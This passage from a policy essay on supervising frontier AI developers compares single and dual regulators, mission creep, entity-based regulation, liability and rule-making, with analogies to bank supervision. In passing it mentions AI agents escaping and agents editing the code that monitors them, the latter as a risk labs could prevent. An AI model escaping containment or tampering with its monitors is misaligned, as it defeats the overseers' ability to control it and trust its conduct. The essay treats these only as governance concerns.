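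A single supervisor could decide quickly, but customers might never learn that officials had weighed their privacy against security. Two supervisors would be more likely to disagree in the open, but if no rule settled their disagreements, a lab could use the conflicting orders as an excuse to ignore both. Britain's prudential regulator can veto the conduct regulator's actions on grounds of financial stability. The International Monetary Fund warned in 2011 that this could limit the conduct regulator's independence and make decisions less certain. A veto for AI should be narrower. It might require a specific danger and a published reason, and lapse after 90 days unless a minister or court renewed it.

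The conflict is harder to settle if it is with an existing privacy regulator, because the AI supervisor cannot overrule the law that regulator enforces. Legislators would have to write the exception. Under any arrangement, the lab should tell customers before it starts keeping their conversations, and should not apply the change to earlier conversations.

### Mission creep and neglect

Wills wants AI supervisors to concentrate on the most serious risks and avoid "mission creep" into areas that other regulators handle better. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* lists privacy and discrimination among the subjects that could distract a supervisor from its main task. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* predicts that political pressure would gradually turn a regulator of models into a regulator of how people use AI. It makes this prediction about SB 1047,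 a frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

This is plausible, because something similar happened at the FSA, where conduct work crowded out less visible prudential work.

But a single body can also neglect conduct in favor of prudential supervision, as the Federal Reserve did when it was slow to act on mortgages. Current frontier AI laws already lean toward the prudential side. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that their purpose is not to protect privacy or civil rights. Even the EU's code of practice narrows "systemic risk" to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

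Leaving everyday harms to other agencies therefore avoids mission creep but risks neglecting those harms. The LessWrong essay recommends clear alternative routes for these concerns but admits that this is "easier said than done". If the other agencies can't see a lab's internal records, they will mostly learn about harm from complaints and lawsuits.

Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that supervision should be a last resort, but that test can still support some conduct supervision. Discrimination by employers that use AI may not justify supervision, because courts and equality agencies already handle discrimination claims. Chatbots' failures with suicidal teenagers are more likely to justify it. In the cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, the lawsuits came after the deaths, and the evidence was in records that only the company or the child could see.

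Legislators can address both kinds of harm in one law without assigning them to one team. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell that combines standards for catastrophic risk with protections for children and support for workers. Such a law could guarantee each job its own budget and staff. Managers then couldn't move security examiners to complaints after bad headlines, or complaints staff to security after an AI agent escaped. They might need to do so in an emergency, so the law could allow temporary transfers that the agency must report to legislators.

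### Entity-based regulation, liability and firmer rules

Some writers on AI policy start from other questions, such as which companies a law should cover or who should pay for harm. Their proposals mostly complement supervision.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want frontier AI laws to apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. The laws might cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. Their main objection to laws that cover models is that the usual threshold, the amount of computation used in training, is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Such models perform better when they use more computing time to produce an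 answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

The threshold is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate training data. Two states might decide differently, so the same model could be covered in one but not the other. A law aimed at companies avoids most of these problems. It can also cover conduct that isn't a property of any model, such as how a lab protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff.

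Entity-based regulation determines which companies to oversee, and supervision is one way to oversee them. Financial supervisors already combine the two by overseeing each bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit to particular requirements, so their proposal would work with either light disclosure or resident examiners. But it suits prudential supervision better than conduct supervision. A company can harm many children with a companion app without spending much on research, so a conduct law would need a different trigger, such as the number of users.

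Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused, which gives it a reason to prevent harm without any official telling it how. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers would be too poor to pay, which is a common objection to relying on liability. It argues that liability is less likely to work for harms that arise when many agents interact, because a victim would struggle to prove which developer caused them. Some victims, like the hospital in the example above, may not know they have a claim until a supervisor tells them.

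Lawsuits and supervision can support each other. The SAFE AI Act would combine them by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. But a lab may be less frank with supervisors if its answers could later appear in court. American law partly addresses this problem for banks by protecting supervisors' opinions and findings from disclosure while leaving the underlying facts available as evidence. The same approach should work for AI labs. A bargain like SB 813, which offers labs immunity in return for private oversight, would instead give up the check that lawsuits provide.

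People who distrust officials' discretion may prefer specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares such rules with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. With specific rules, labs know what they have to do and officials have less room for favouritism. But if legislators write the rules too early, labs may have to keep using a safeguard that doesn't work. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having regulators watch closely how labs apply them, and probably moving towards rules over time.

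Supervisors would help supply the knowledge needed to write good rules. If they found in a horizontal review that every lab could, at little cost, stop its agents from editing the code that monitors them, the government could require all labs to do so. Examiners could then check compliance in an afternoon and spend the rest of their visit on dangers that no rule yet covers.
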